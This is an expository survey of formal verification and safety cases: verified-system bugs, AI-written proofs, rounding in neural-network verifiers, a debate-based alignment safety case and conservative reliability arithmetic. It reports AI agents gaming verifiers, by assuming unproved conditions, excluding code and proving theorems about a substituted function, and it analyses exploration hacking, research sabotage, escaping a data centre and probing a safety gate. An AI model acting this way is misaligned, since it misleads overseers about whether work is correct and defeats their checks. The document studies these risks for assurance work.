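Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems that keep copies of data on several servers and have machine-checked proofs. IronFleet and Verdi make a group of servers behave like one server, even if some of them crash. Chapar is a data store that guarantees causal consistency, meaning a client that can see an effect can also see its cause. The team found 16 bugs by reviewing and testing the code.

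Eleven of the errors were in the *shim layer*, the thin layer of code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. One of these broke Chapar's guarantee. Client A stores the value "NA" under a key and then replaces it with "Request". Client B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under a second key. The network then delivers a duplicate of A's first update to the server that client C uses. That server applies the old update again, so C reads "Reply" under the second key but "NA" under the first, even though B stored "Reply" after reading "Request".

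Before applying an update, a Chapar server checked that it had already applied everything the update depended on. An old update always passes this check, so the check doesn't stop the server from applying a duplicate. The algorithm assumed a reliable network, but the servers exchanged updates through UDP, a simple internet protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. Chapar's developers replied that causal consistency holds if the network behaves as the proof assumes. This is true, but it doesn't protect clients when the network violates that assumption.

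Nine of the eleven shim bugs could make servers crash or hang. One of these nine also let a client hide extra commands inside a request, because the server treated a line break in the client's data as the start of a new command.

Three bugs were in the verification tools. The most alarming was in the program that ran IronFleet's verifier on each file. If the underlying prover crashed, this program reported that the file had passed, even if the file contained a false assertion. The prover supplied with IronFleet did crash, because its package combined a 64-bit program with 32-bit libraries.

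The last two errors were in specifications. IronFleet's server carries out each request exactly once, but its specification didn't require this. The team disabled the code that recognises repeated requests by changing seven lines, and the altered server still passed verification. IronFleet's developers said they already knew about the omission and that their definition of correctness didn't include this property. In Chapar, a check in an example client tested a condition that was always true at that point, so it could never fail.

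Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate, despite looking specifically for them during a search of more than eight months. Protocols are notoriously hard to implement, and the bug reports of four unverified systems in real use included 12 protocol bugs from a single year. Those systems are much larger, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the proofs do seem to have worked where they applied. A mistake in verified code can cause a failure the proof covers only if a matching flaw in the specification or the verifier hides it, while a mistake in the unverified shim layer can cause a failure by itself. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no shim bugs.

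The proofs also showed where to test, because verified code relies on particular assumptions about the network and the disk, and testers can try to violate each one. The team built a toolkit that duplicates and reorders packets, interrupts disk writes and makes operating system calls fail. It also disables parts of the verified code to see whether verification still passes, and gives the verifier programs that it ought to reject. These tests detect 13 of the 16 bugs. One of the bugs they miss was in a function that ran out of memory when a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The verifier's output included that function, but the proof didn't cover memory use.

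The team wrote the toolkit after finding most of the bugs, so it would probably detect a smaller share of the bugs in a new system. They also didn't look for bugs in the operating system, the hardware or the core of the verifier, so the study doesn't show that those parts are safe to ignore.

### Verified software written by AI

AI agents have greatly reduced the work of producing verified software, and they now often write the specification as well as the code. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes agents that wrote security software in Ada/SPARK, a programming language designed for proofs. The verifier proved all 49,280 conditions it generated from the code. In a rough comparison, verifying similar software by hand took 20 to 40 times as much work as supervising the agents.

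The software still contained errors. One was in FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers. A routine that encodes a message as a list of numbers always put two bits into each number, which is correct for the smallest version of the scheme but wrong for the larger ones. For this scheme, the agents had proved only that the code had no run-time errors, such as reading past the end of a list. The specification did not state what the routine should compute, so a wrong result did not violate it. The smallest version passed its published test cases, and only the test cases for the larger versions exposed the error.

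In another program, an agent swapped two inputs in the formula for encryption keys. Two copies of this program would still have communicated correctly. The error appeared only when the program connected to OpenSSH, which other people had written, and the first encrypted message came out wrong.

The agents also found ways around the verifier. When one couldn't prove some conditions, it told the verifier to assume them and reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent excluded code from the proof instead. A report that every condition has been proved therefore shows little unless it also lists what the proof assumes and leaves out.

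Human review doesn't catch every faulty specification. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 43 software projects with 2,705 hand-reviewed specifications. The team then let AI agents submit machine-checked proofs that a specification was wrong. This uncovered 38 defective specifications across nine projects, and the team repaired all 38. One project had two rules that no program could satisfy together. The first required a function to accept the character "=" as padding, and the second required it to reject every character between "9" and "A", a range that includes "=".

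Four specifications were false for extremely long inputs, and the team's first correction was false for even longer ones.

This kind of audit finds specifications that are false or contradictory, but it can't find ones that are true and too weak. For example, some agents had to write a program that assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. They replaced an efficient method with one that tries every assignment. Their programs met the specification, which didn't mention speed, but would be far too slow for real use.

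A more serious problem came up while Ye and colleagues were developing the benchmark. An agent proved a theorem about one function but had the computer run another. It had defined the function in the proof to return whatever answer the specification required, so the theorem was trivially true. The function that ran was an ordinary shortest-path program, which gave the same answers as the reference program on 20,440 test graphs. Testing would have revealed no problem, even though the proof did not apply to the program that ran. The benchmark now rejects solutions that make this substitution.

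*SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested how much specifications help a model write code that passes hidden tests. The study gave Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have since overtaken, 500 programming problems from existing projects. Without a specification, the model's code passed the tests for 85.0% of them. When the model also had to write a formal specification and verify its code against it, the rate hardly changed (83.8% to 85.6%, depending on the verifier). Supplying a correct specification raised the rate to about 95%. Part of this gain came from learning which functions to change, but that information alone raised the rate only to 88.2%.

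Only 56% of the specifications that the model wrote passed an audit. Most of those rejected covered too little of the required behaviour. A repair often involves several functions, and a specification can describe one of them perfectly but place no constraints on the others. The auditors were also language models, so the 56% is an estimate.

The study also shows why tests can't simply replace the proof. Of the 425 solutions that passed every hidden test without a specification, auditors found 134 that behaved differently from the correct solution on some other input.

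An outdated assumption can also remain in a proof that a checker accepts. Wang (2026), in *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs*, used an AI agent to extend the proof of a garbage collector, a program that reclaims unused memory. The old version assumed that older objects never point to newer ones, and the new version was meant to allow such pointers. After the checker accepted the main theorem, an audit found the old assumption still among the conditions connecting the theorem to the program. Wang points out that a person can realistically review the statements and definitions because they are far shorter than the proofs.

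### Networks that round their numbers

Verifiers for neural networks usually try to prove that small changes to an input can't change the output much. For example, a verifier might prove that a network gives the same label to every image within a set distance of a given photograph. The proof normally assumes exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds after almost every operation.

A 64-bit floating-point number, the usual high-precision format, has 53 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to $2^{53}$, which is about nine quadrillion, but only even numbers just above that. Adding 1 to $2^{53}$ therefore has no effect, because the computer rounds the result back to $2^{53}$. The order of the operations then determines the answer:

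$$(2^{53}+1)-2^{53}=0,\qquad (2^{53}-2^{53})+1=1.$$

The exact answer is 1 in both cases. Neural networks add up long lists of numbers, and the order of addition depends on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the network handles at once. The order can also vary between runs.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity proved in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) that limits that hold for the exact network's output may not hold for the deployed network's. Many verifiers account for rounding in their own calculations, but only to get reliable limits for the exact network. The team also built misleading networks for recognising handwritten digits. One classified 98.11% of test images correctly with 32-bit numbers and 0.11% with 64-bit numbers. Another, running on a graphics processor with the PyTorch library, scored 98.11% when it handled ten images at a time and 0.11% one at a time.

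All eight verifiers in the experiment missed the harmful behaviour in a network that depended on precision. Of three networks that depended on the order of addition, they all caught it in the easiest and missed it in the hardest. But the hardest network behaved normally in every environment the team tried.

These networks were built to deceive, so the results don't show how often rounding matters in ordinary ones. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, had earlier found false guarantees for unaltered networks by adjusting images until the verifier's claim only just held. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, searched unmodified test images and found no false guarantees for three normally trained networks at the usual distances. After Murray altered the weights of one of these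 networks, it still classified 98.33% of images correctly, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. But 24 of the approved images had a close neighbour that the network labelled differently.

Rounding is therefore probably a small risk for a network that developers trained themselves. The risk is much larger if somebody else supplied the weights, because a certifier that assumes exact numbers cannot distinguish the two cases.

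One remedy is fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number as a whole multiple of a fixed small unit. As long as the numbers stay within range, adding them in a different order gives the same result, and designers can bound the remaining rounding error. Programmers use the same method when they store money in whole pence.

Another remedy is to include the deployment environment in the proof. If the deployed software performs operations in a fixed order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules, the bounds it computes also hold for the real network. The guarantee then applies only to that set-up, so changing the library or the number of images per batch may invalidate it. Murray instead calculates how far rounding could move the outputs and requires a correspondingly larger safety margin. This method works for fairly simple kinds of network and loses few guarantees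 on most of the networks tested.

Developers can also try to verify the network's actual code, though *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports mixed results from earlier attempts. It notes that SoftSign, a function used inside some networks, never decreases in exact arithmetic but can decrease when computed with 32-bit numbers.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

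*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists the problems on which the leading tools competed. Most of the benchmarks use networks with fewer than four million parameters, and the sentence-classification benchmark uses one with about 4,000. The largest network, an image classifier, has 138 million. The competition included 18 questions about it, with an average time limit of 20 minutes each. The frontier model that Buhl and colleagues sketch for their safety case has a trillion parameters, over 7,000 times as many as the image classifier.

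Simpler methods can handle larger networks. Murray notes that recent work has applied a quick check, based on how fast a network's output can change, to models with a billion parameters. The check only shows that small changes to an input leave the label the same, which is useful for a camera but doesn't establish that an agent will obey a stop request. For a large language-model agent, developers can much more easily prove something about the programs around the network, such as the refund gate.

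Rounding has also been a problem in the competition. In earlier years, the rules allowed small numerical deviations in counterexamples, so two opposite answers to the same question could in principle both count as correct. The competition now tests every counterexample with one fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases could still give different results in other setups.

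AI also writes verifiers now. A coding agent spent two months writing the one that came second in 2026. Anyone relying on a result from such a verifier has to trust its code, unless it also outputs a proof that a simpler program can check.

### Checks on the implementation

Checking the specification comes first, because the later checks are of little use if the proof is about the wrong property.

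1. Read the proved statement and every definition it uses, and compare them with the original requirement. Then break the program on purpose. If the refund gate still passes verification after someone deletes the comparison with £500, the specification doesn't require the limit.
2. List what the verified code expects from the network, the disk, the clock and other services, and write a test that violates each expectation. For the refund gate, testers could send every request twice, deliver requests out of order, and cut the power between a payment and the saving of the new total. They should also connect the program to software that somebody else wrote.
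3. Give the verifier a false statement and make sure that it rejects it. Stop the verifier halfway through and make sure that the build fails. Get a list of everything the proof assumes and all the code it leaves out, and have a person approve each entry.
4. Find out which number format the proof uses and which one the deployed system uses. For a neural network, also record the processor, the library and the batch size. If the proof is about exact numbers, look for a bound on the rounding error and compare it with the proof's margin.
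5. Confirm that the verified version is the one that runs, for example by comparing digital fingerprints of the files. Check that no setting substitutes another function and that no refund can bypass the gate. Developers often compress a network or train it further before release, and a proof about the earlier network doesn't automatically cover the new one.

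## A safety case built around a theorem: the debate example

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, outline a safety case built around a theorem about training. They call their sketch the first to use such theory as its central evidence. The case has to show that a hypothetical AI agent, slightly better than people at AI research and used internally by an AI company, won't sabotage the company's research, for example by reporting false results. They conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques, but the sketch makes it easy to see which evidence is missing.

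### Training by debate

Reinforcement learning needs a grader, and people may be unable to grade an AI system that knows more than they do. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* as a solution. One model gives an answer, a second model attacks it, a human judge decides who won, and training rewards the winner.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that submits a large change to a program. The opposing model claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first model defends the function step by step, and the dispute narrows to a single library call, then to which version of the library is in use. The judge can check the version without reading the program.

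A debate like this follows one path through an enormous tree of possible arguments. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with little time can settle questions far too hard for the judge alone. But perfect play can require unlimited computing power, and debaters without it can get stuck.

Suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. The opponent can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, but to win, it must point to a range that contains a factor, and nobody knows a fast way to find one. The dishonest debater therefore wins, even though both debaters know that the argument is wrong somewhere. This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it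 came up in experiments with human debaters.

### What the prover-estimator theorem proves

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. A *prover* answers the question and splits its argument into subclaims. An *estimator* gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is too high or too low, says which, and splits that subclaim. Each round is scored on the difference between the estimator's earlier probability for a claim and the probability implied by its estimates for the subclaims. The prover gains in proportion to the difference if it named the right direction, and otherwise loses. In the last round, a human judgment replaces the estimate. The estimator's payoff is always the opposite of the prover's.

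In the example of the 600-digit number, the estimator can give each "no factor here" claim a 90% chance of being true. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it will probably pick a true claim, for which the estimate is off by only 0.1. If it hides the flaw again in the next round, the estimate is off by about 0.01. The prover therefore gains almost nothing from the trick.

The main result concerns a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which the prover commits to a strategy, the estimator responds optimally, and the prover could not have done better by committing to a different one. In every approximate equilibrium of this kind, the prover answers less than a fraction $\varepsilon'$ of questions wrongly if two assumptions hold. The first, *provability*, is that the prover can answer every subclaim correctly. The second, *stability*, is that small errors about the subclaims have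 only a small effect on the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion can have at most an $s$% chance of being wrong, where $s$ is the stability number, written $\rho$ in the paper.

For an argument from ten true pieces of evidence, more than half of which must hold up, $s$ is 2. For a proof with ten steps that must all be right, $s$ is 10. A debate that zooms in $d$ times can tolerate departures from the ideal of at most

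$$\delta=\frac{\varepsilon'}{5\,s^{\,d+1}}.$$

Provability and stability can each fail on at most a fraction $\delta$ of the questions. The debaters must also play well enough that neither could gain $\delta$ or more by changing strategy, even though the last round alone can be worth up to 1. For an error rate of 1% and $d=5$, $\delta$ is about 0.00003 if $s$ is 2, so each assumption can fail on at most one question in 32,000. If $s$ is 10, the limit is one in 500 million.

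The estimator may also need a great deal of computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a good enough estimator exists with a size of order $q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2/\delta^2$, counted in steps that may each call on the prover's abilities. Here $q$ is the number of subclaims in each round and $n$ is the length of the question. With ten subclaims and $s=2$, the size is about $3\times10^{20}$ times $n$, leaving out a constant factor. This is an upper limit, and a real estimator might be far smaller, but the estimator is "efficient" mainly in the sense that its size grows slowly with the length of the question. UK AISI lists reducing this computing requirement as an open problem. The proof also gives no practical way to build the estimator, because the construction uses the true answers at every step.

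By the theorem, a prover that has only unstable arguments loses on average whether it is honest or not, so a failure of stability makes the method less useful but doesn't reward false answers. Long mathematical proofs are an example of unstable arguments, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a proof checker handle those.

Their July 2026 revision reports that the main theorem in an earlier preprint contained an error. The definition of stability used the wrong kind of probability, and three members of the team found and fixed the problem. Buhl and colleagues wrote their sketch before the theorem was published. Anyone who cites the theorem in a safety case should therefore specify the version.

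### The four claims

The sketch breaks the safety of the agent down into four claims.

| Claim | Proof or calculation | Measurement | Assumption or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium | Efficient debaters in equilibrium exist | Further training brings little improvement, and the outputs look reasonable | Training can find the equilibrium, and the models do not hold back |
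| In equilibrium, the agent errs in at most a share $\varepsilon'$ of cases | Debate gives nearly the same answers as the full tree of arguments | Trial debates compare human judgments with known answers | The full tree gives true answers, and small changes do not alter them |
| The error rate stays below $\varepsilon$ in deployment | A limit on losses during continued training | Checks that developers have set up this training correctly | Retraining is frequent enough to keep up with new situations |
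| That error rate cannot cause unacceptable harm | The expected number of bad actions | No direct measurement | Experts have correctly judged how many bad actions serious harm takes |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem supports the second claim and the existence part of the first. The second claim still needs further support, because the theorem defines a correct answer in terms of human judgments. Buhl and colleagues imagine a process that explores every argument and counterargument and asks a judge about the end of every branch. This process needs far too many resources to run. The theorem is meant to show that debate gives nearly the same answers, but it doesn't show that those answers are true.

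They might be false if judges share a bias, since random mistakes should average out over training but systematic ones won't. A debater could also use one word in two senses in different branches, and judges who see only the ends of branches might miss it. Cross-examination prevents this in some forms of debate, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it. In practice, a model would usually stand in for the human judges, so the developers would also need evidence that it imitates them faithfully.

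Buhl and colleagues left two evidence boxes in their diagram empty. One is for stability, which the theorem assumes but nobody had shown to hold for real research questions. The other is for the claim that the main obstacle to reaching the right equilibrium is models holding back during training, which they call mostly a hunch.

### From an equilibrium to a trained network

The theorem describes equilibria that training could reach, so to apply it to a particular network, developers need evidence that training reached one. If scores have stopped rising, that shows at most a *local* equilibrium, in which neither model would benefit from a small change to itself. The theorem applies only to an approximate *global* equilibrium, in which neither would benefit much from any change of strategy. As evidence that training can find one, the sketch cites algorithms that quickly solve Stackelberg games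 small enough to write out as a table. Debate between language models is not such a game, and Buhl and colleagues call this evidence weak.

Scores can also stop rising because of *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying a strategy that would score well, so that training can't reinforce it. Suppose the estimator could recognize a certain kind of false result but never acts on that ability. Training then has no successful example to reward. The scores level off just as they would at a real equilibrium, and the prover continues to produce the false results without penalty.

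The sketch therefore requires an *exploration guarantee*, which is evidence that the models are not missing much reward. Buhl and colleagues didn't know how to obtain a robust one and call this a major gap. They suggest, among other things, freezing the prover and training the estimator further. If the prover's reward hardly falls, the estimator had probably not been missing much reward. This test is convincing only if the estimator doesn't hold back in the extra training too. They also suggest estimating how well the debater should be able to do from the best of many attempts by a trusted model. But a trusted model is likely to be weaker, so a debater could hold back a little and still beat it.

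An exploration guarantee would have a big advantage over other ways of ruling out deception, because developers wouldn't have to define scheming or find it inside the network. They would only have to compare the reward a model gets with the reward it could get. But the guarantee is valuable only if the reward is right, so it depends on the second claim.

UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* lists measuring and preventing exploration hacking among its open problems, along with testing stability. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) conclude that it is a possible failure mode of reinforcement learning on sufficiently capable models. In debate training with small models, Brown, Kirch and colleagues found that weaker judges and longer debates slowed the removal of bad behaviour.

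In June 2026, Irving, Jacob Pfau and other researchers announced that they were leaving UK AISI to found Resolution, a nonprofit that combines theory with experiments. They wrote in the announcement that debate is useless if its equilibria are safe but practical training can't reach them. They plan to prove theorems that make assumptions about training, then bring real training as close to those assumptions as they can. They don't intend to prove guarantees for neural networks.

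### How much harm the remaining errors can do

Even if the first two claims hold, the agent will sometimes be wrong. Buhl and colleagues therefore restrict the case to a low-stakes setting, where a few decisions can do only a little damage. Their agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a data centre with no outside connection, and produces something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. A separate checking model debates the paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time.

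Training also continues during deployment. Debates evaluate the agent's actions, and the developers retrain it after every $k$ steps, so that it can adapt when its work changes. Let $\rho$ now stand for the most that a single decision can cost, and let $T$ be the total number of decisions. If the training reward is perfect, the total loss compared with a fully aligned system can be kept to order

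$$\rho\,k\,\sqrt{T}.$$

The average loss per decision then shrinks as $T$ grows. Buhl and colleagues add a second term, $\rho\,\varepsilon' T$, for errors that training doesn't remove when the reward is imperfect. If $k$ is 10 and $\varepsilon'$ is 1%, the two terms are equal after a million decisions, ignoring constant factors. After 100 million, the second term is ten times the first. Continued training can stop the error rate from drifting, but damage from the remaining errors keeps accumulating.

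The fourth claim compares the number of errors with the number of bad actions needed to cause serious harm. A hypothetical agent that takes 2,000 actions in one run with a 1% error rate makes 20 errors on average. Buhl and colleagues cautiously treat every error as if a hostile agent had chosen it, so the safety case fails if 20 or fewer bad actions are enough to cause serious harm. If changing one number in a data file could reverse the paper's conclusion without the checker noticing, a single error would be enough.

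The average also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. If errors were independent, only about one run in 20,000 would contain 40 or more. But an agent that behaves perfectly in 99 runs and takes 2,000 bad actions in the hundredth has the same 1% error rate. The theorem limits only the average error over questions, so it doesn't exclude this pattern. Continued training might interrupt the bad run if the debates detect the first bad actions and the developers retrain the agent before the run ends.

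Errors could also add up across runs. Resets are meant to prevent this, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the resets, and that separate runs might coordinate without communicating because they all use the same model. If a single mistake could be disastrous, the fourth claim fails. The third fails too, because retraining after the mistake would come too late.

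### Experiments with debate

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes the first attempt to train language models with the prover-estimator protocol. The models had one, three and eight billion parameters and debated questions about long passages of text, while a stronger model judged the final subclaims. The training failed. In the smallest version, the estimator's accuracy stayed at about 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The larger versions did not clearly improve either. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability close to one half.

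Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and the way gradient-based training works, and argue that scale alone doesn't explain it. Their experiment is too small to establish this. They trained the smallest version for at most 100 iterations and updated the prover once every five, which allows only about 20 updates. The prover hardly changed from its starting point. The models also didn't play quite the game the theorem describes, because Guan and Hou trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities, whereas the theorem's estimator receives the opposite of the prover's reward.

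The experiment is more informative about how failed assumptions can reinforce one another. Incoherent subclaims made the judge's verdicts unreliable, which made it harder for the estimator to learn good probabilities. The prover's reward depends on the estimator's errors, so that reward also became a poor training signal. Guan and Hou recommend first making the judge reliable, then training the estimator alone on good subclaims, and then training both models together.

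Other researchers have studied whether debate helps a weak judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, compared it with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed. Debate did better on problems in code, logic and maths, but only if the judge was above a certain level of ability. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also tests whether debate gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal, in fields where experimenters can check the answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trains a strong model on the signals of a weak judge that stays fixed.

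These results are encouraging for the second claim, because the safety case needs judgments good enough to reward correct answers. However, better judgments don't show that training has reached an equilibrium, and success on problems with known answers may not carry over to research questions whose answers are unknown.

### A criticism from safety engineering

Feakins, Habli and Morgan argue more broadly in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases for frontier AI neglect most of the process used in industries such as aerospace and nuclear power, and serve to justify a finished system shortly before release. In those industries, engineers start the safety case early in a system's development. They identify hazards, assess and control the risks, and keep the case up to date until the system goes out of service. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft engine is safe because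 of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because test planes haven't crashed. Without that process, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that only confirms what the developer had already decided.

This criticism applies only partly to the debate sketch, whose central evidence concerns how developers train the agent before and during deployment. But Buhl and colleagues start from a training method and work out what it could show, rather than starting from the hazards as a safety engineer would. They identify three hazards: the agent could sabotage research, smuggle out malicious code with its results, or escape from the data centre. They develop the argument only for sabotage. They also say little about the organization around the agent, such as who could switch off the continued training, or what would stop a company in a hurry from skipping the check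 on the finished paper, though they do suggest regular external verification that the company follows its own procedure.

*Safety cases for frontier AI*, the 2024 paper by Buhl and colleagues, is one of the main targets of the criticism, but it already partly answers it. It mentions that developers in some industries write the safety case before building the system and update it throughout the system's life, and it suggests using safety cases to decide whether to begin a training run. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the paper covers these steps, but only briefly. For an agent trained by debate, following the established practice would mean writing the case before training and deciding in advance what to do if nobody can supply an exploration guarantee.

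## Deciding how much credit a proof earns

Once a developer has a theorem, some measurements and a list of untested assumptions, someone still has to decide what failure probability to claim. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, derived the most cautious answer for an expert who is confident, but not certain, that a program's failure rate is below some level. The same arithmetic works for a theorem. Suppose the theorem limits the probability of failure to $y$ when its assumptions hold, and the probability that some assumption fails is $x$. If one does fail, the theorem sets no limit, so a cautious assessor supposes that the system is then certain to fail. The probability of failure is therefore at most

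$$(1-x)\,y+x \;=\; x+y-xy.$$

If $y$ is one in a million and $x$ is 5%, the lowest bound the developer can claim is 5.0001%. A stronger theorem, with $y$ at one in a billion, would lower that bound by less than one in a million. Halving $x$, the doubt about the assumptions, would nearly halve it.

Bishop and colleagues had seen people reason less carefully in the early 1990s, when British regulators were licensing the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. The reactor has a software-based protection system to shut it down in an emergency. This system was originally required to fail on at most one demand in 10,000, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that one in 1,000 would be enough. Some people then seem to have argued that, since they were reasonably confident of one in 10,000, they could treat one in 1,000 as certain. By the formula, that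 step requires 99.91% confidence in the one-in-10,000 figure.

The rule is so harsh because it treats the system as certain to fail whenever an assumption is false. If separate evidence, perhaps from tests or a backup system, shows that the system would fail with probability at most $z$ in that case, the claimed failure probability falls to $(1-x)y+xz$. With a 5% doubt and $z$ at one in 1,000, it is about 5 in 100,000.

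### A backup that may be perfect

Sizewell B also has a second protection system, which is much simpler and hardwired, and either system can shut the reactor down. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) analyses pairs like this. Channel A is complex, and engineers expect it to fail occasionally. Channel B is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may contain no fault that could cause a dangerous failure. Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel *possibly perfect*. Its *probability of imperfection* is the probability that it contains at least one such fault.

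Let $p_A$ be the probability that channel A fails on a given demand and $p_B$ the probability that channel B is imperfect. If B is perfect, the system can't fail. If B is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume that it fails whenever A does. The system then fails only if A fails and B is imperfect. B's imperfection is a fixed fact about its design, so it gives no information about whether A will fail on the next demand. The probability of system failure is therefore at most

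$$p_A\times p_B.$$

If channel A fails once in 1,000 demands and channel B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most one in 100,000. A proof that leaves a 1% doubt about B can therefore reduce the claimed failure rate a hundredfold. Multiplying the failure rates of two ordinary channels would be a mistake, because a demand that is hard for one is often hard for the other.

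The product holds only under several conditions. Each channel must be able to make the system safe on its own, and the two must share almost no machinery. Perfection must cover the whole channel, including its sensors and the choice of requirement, so a valid proof of the software is not enough. The assessor's doubts about the two channels must also be unrelated. If A fails a test because its developers misunderstood what the reactor needs, B's developers may have misunderstood it too.

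Littlewood and Rushby deal with shared causes by adding a term $C$, the probability of a fault that defeats both channels:

$$C+(1-C)\,p_A\,p_B.$$

With $C$ at one in 100,000 and the earlier values for the channels, the limit is about 2 in 100,000. Even if $p_A$ and $p_B$ both fell to one in 10,000, the limit would still be about one in 100,000. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, point out that multiplying $p_A$ by $p_B$ deals with the channels' failures but doesn't settle how to handle an assessor whose beliefs about the channels are linked. One answer, from Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo, is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Someone who is 95% sure that $p_A$ is below one in 10,000, and 90% sure of the same for $p_B$, can be 85% sure that the system's failure probability is below one in 100 million.

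A language-model agent (A) behind a simple gate (B) looks like a pair of this kind, but the agent might search for faults in the gate, which a reactor's main protection system doesn't do with its backup. If the agent finds a way past the gate and then attempts forbidden actions more often, A's failure rate depends on whether B is imperfect, and the two probabilities can no longer be multiplied. A cautious assessor would then set $p_A$ to 1 and claim only $p_B$, which is 1% in the example instead of one in 100,000.

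Littlewood and Rushby extend the analysis to monitors, which can also cause harm through false alarms. On an American Airlines flight in 1997, a monitor flagged a failed data connection because it received roll rates above 40 degrees per second, which its design treated as impossible. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. An automatic reset blanked the pilots' displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor had met its requirement, so a proof of this would have deserved no credit for guarding against the accident.

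### Combining a proof with tests

The worst case under the conservative rule is a system that always fails, and a single passed test rules that out. Suppose an expert is 99% confident that a program's failure rate is at most one in 2,000, or 0.05%. Before any tests, the rule supports claiming a failure rate of about 1%. After 50 clean runs, according to Bishop and colleagues, that falls to about 0.06%. More clean runs can't bring it below 0.05%, because the expert has expressed no belief in any lower rate.

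The claim can keep falling if the expert thinks the program may have no faults at all. Bishop and colleagues expect experts to find this easier to judge than a tiny failure rate, because a simple program with a formal proof may just be completely right. Suppose the expert gives this a probability of 90%, and that otherwise the program fails with some unknown probability $z$ on each run. After 1,000 clean runs, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the next run fails as

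$$\frac{0.1\,(1-z)^{1000}\,z}{0.9+0.1\,(1-z)^{1000}}.$$

The cautious assessor looks for the value of $z$ that makes this largest. If $z$ is one in 100, the program would almost certainly have failed already, and the result is about one in 20 million. If $z$ is one in a million, the program would probably pass every test, but it is also very unlikely to fail next time, and the result is about one in ten million. The worst value is close to one in 1,000. Such a program passes all 1,000 tests with a probability of about 0.37, so the result is

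$$\frac{0.1\times0.37\times0.001}{0.9+0.037}\approx 0.00004,$$

or about 4 in 100,000.

From the tests alone, people usually calculate a 95% upper limit on the failure rate. A program that fails 3 times in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing 1,000 tests, so the clean runs support the claim that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. The expert's figure measures something different, the probability that the next run fails, averaged over what the expert believes. The actual failure rate may be much lower than the 95% limit, so comparing the two figures directly makes the proof seem to improve the result by a factor of 75. For an expert who starts with the 90% belief, the 95% limit is about 0.75 in 1,000, so the belief lowers the limit by a factor of four.

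The advantage is greater over a long deployment. If the program has to run 10,000 more times, the worst-case probability of at least one failure is about 7% with the 90% belief, because a fault-free program never fails. An assessor who starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely gets about 91%. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive worst-case probabilities of this kind for future operation without failure.

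### When the combined figure is wrong

The result depends heavily on the expert's 90% belief that the software is fault-free. If that belief is 50%, the worst-case probability that the next run fails rises from 0.004% to about 0.03%, and at 10% it is about 0.1%. A machine-checked proof doesn't justify 90% by itself, since Fonseca's study found bugs in all three of the verified systems it examined. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* proposes basing that belief on the operating record of earlier, similar systems. That could work for a series of similar protection systems, but it is much harder for a frontier model, which may differ from its predecessor in ways nobody has identified.

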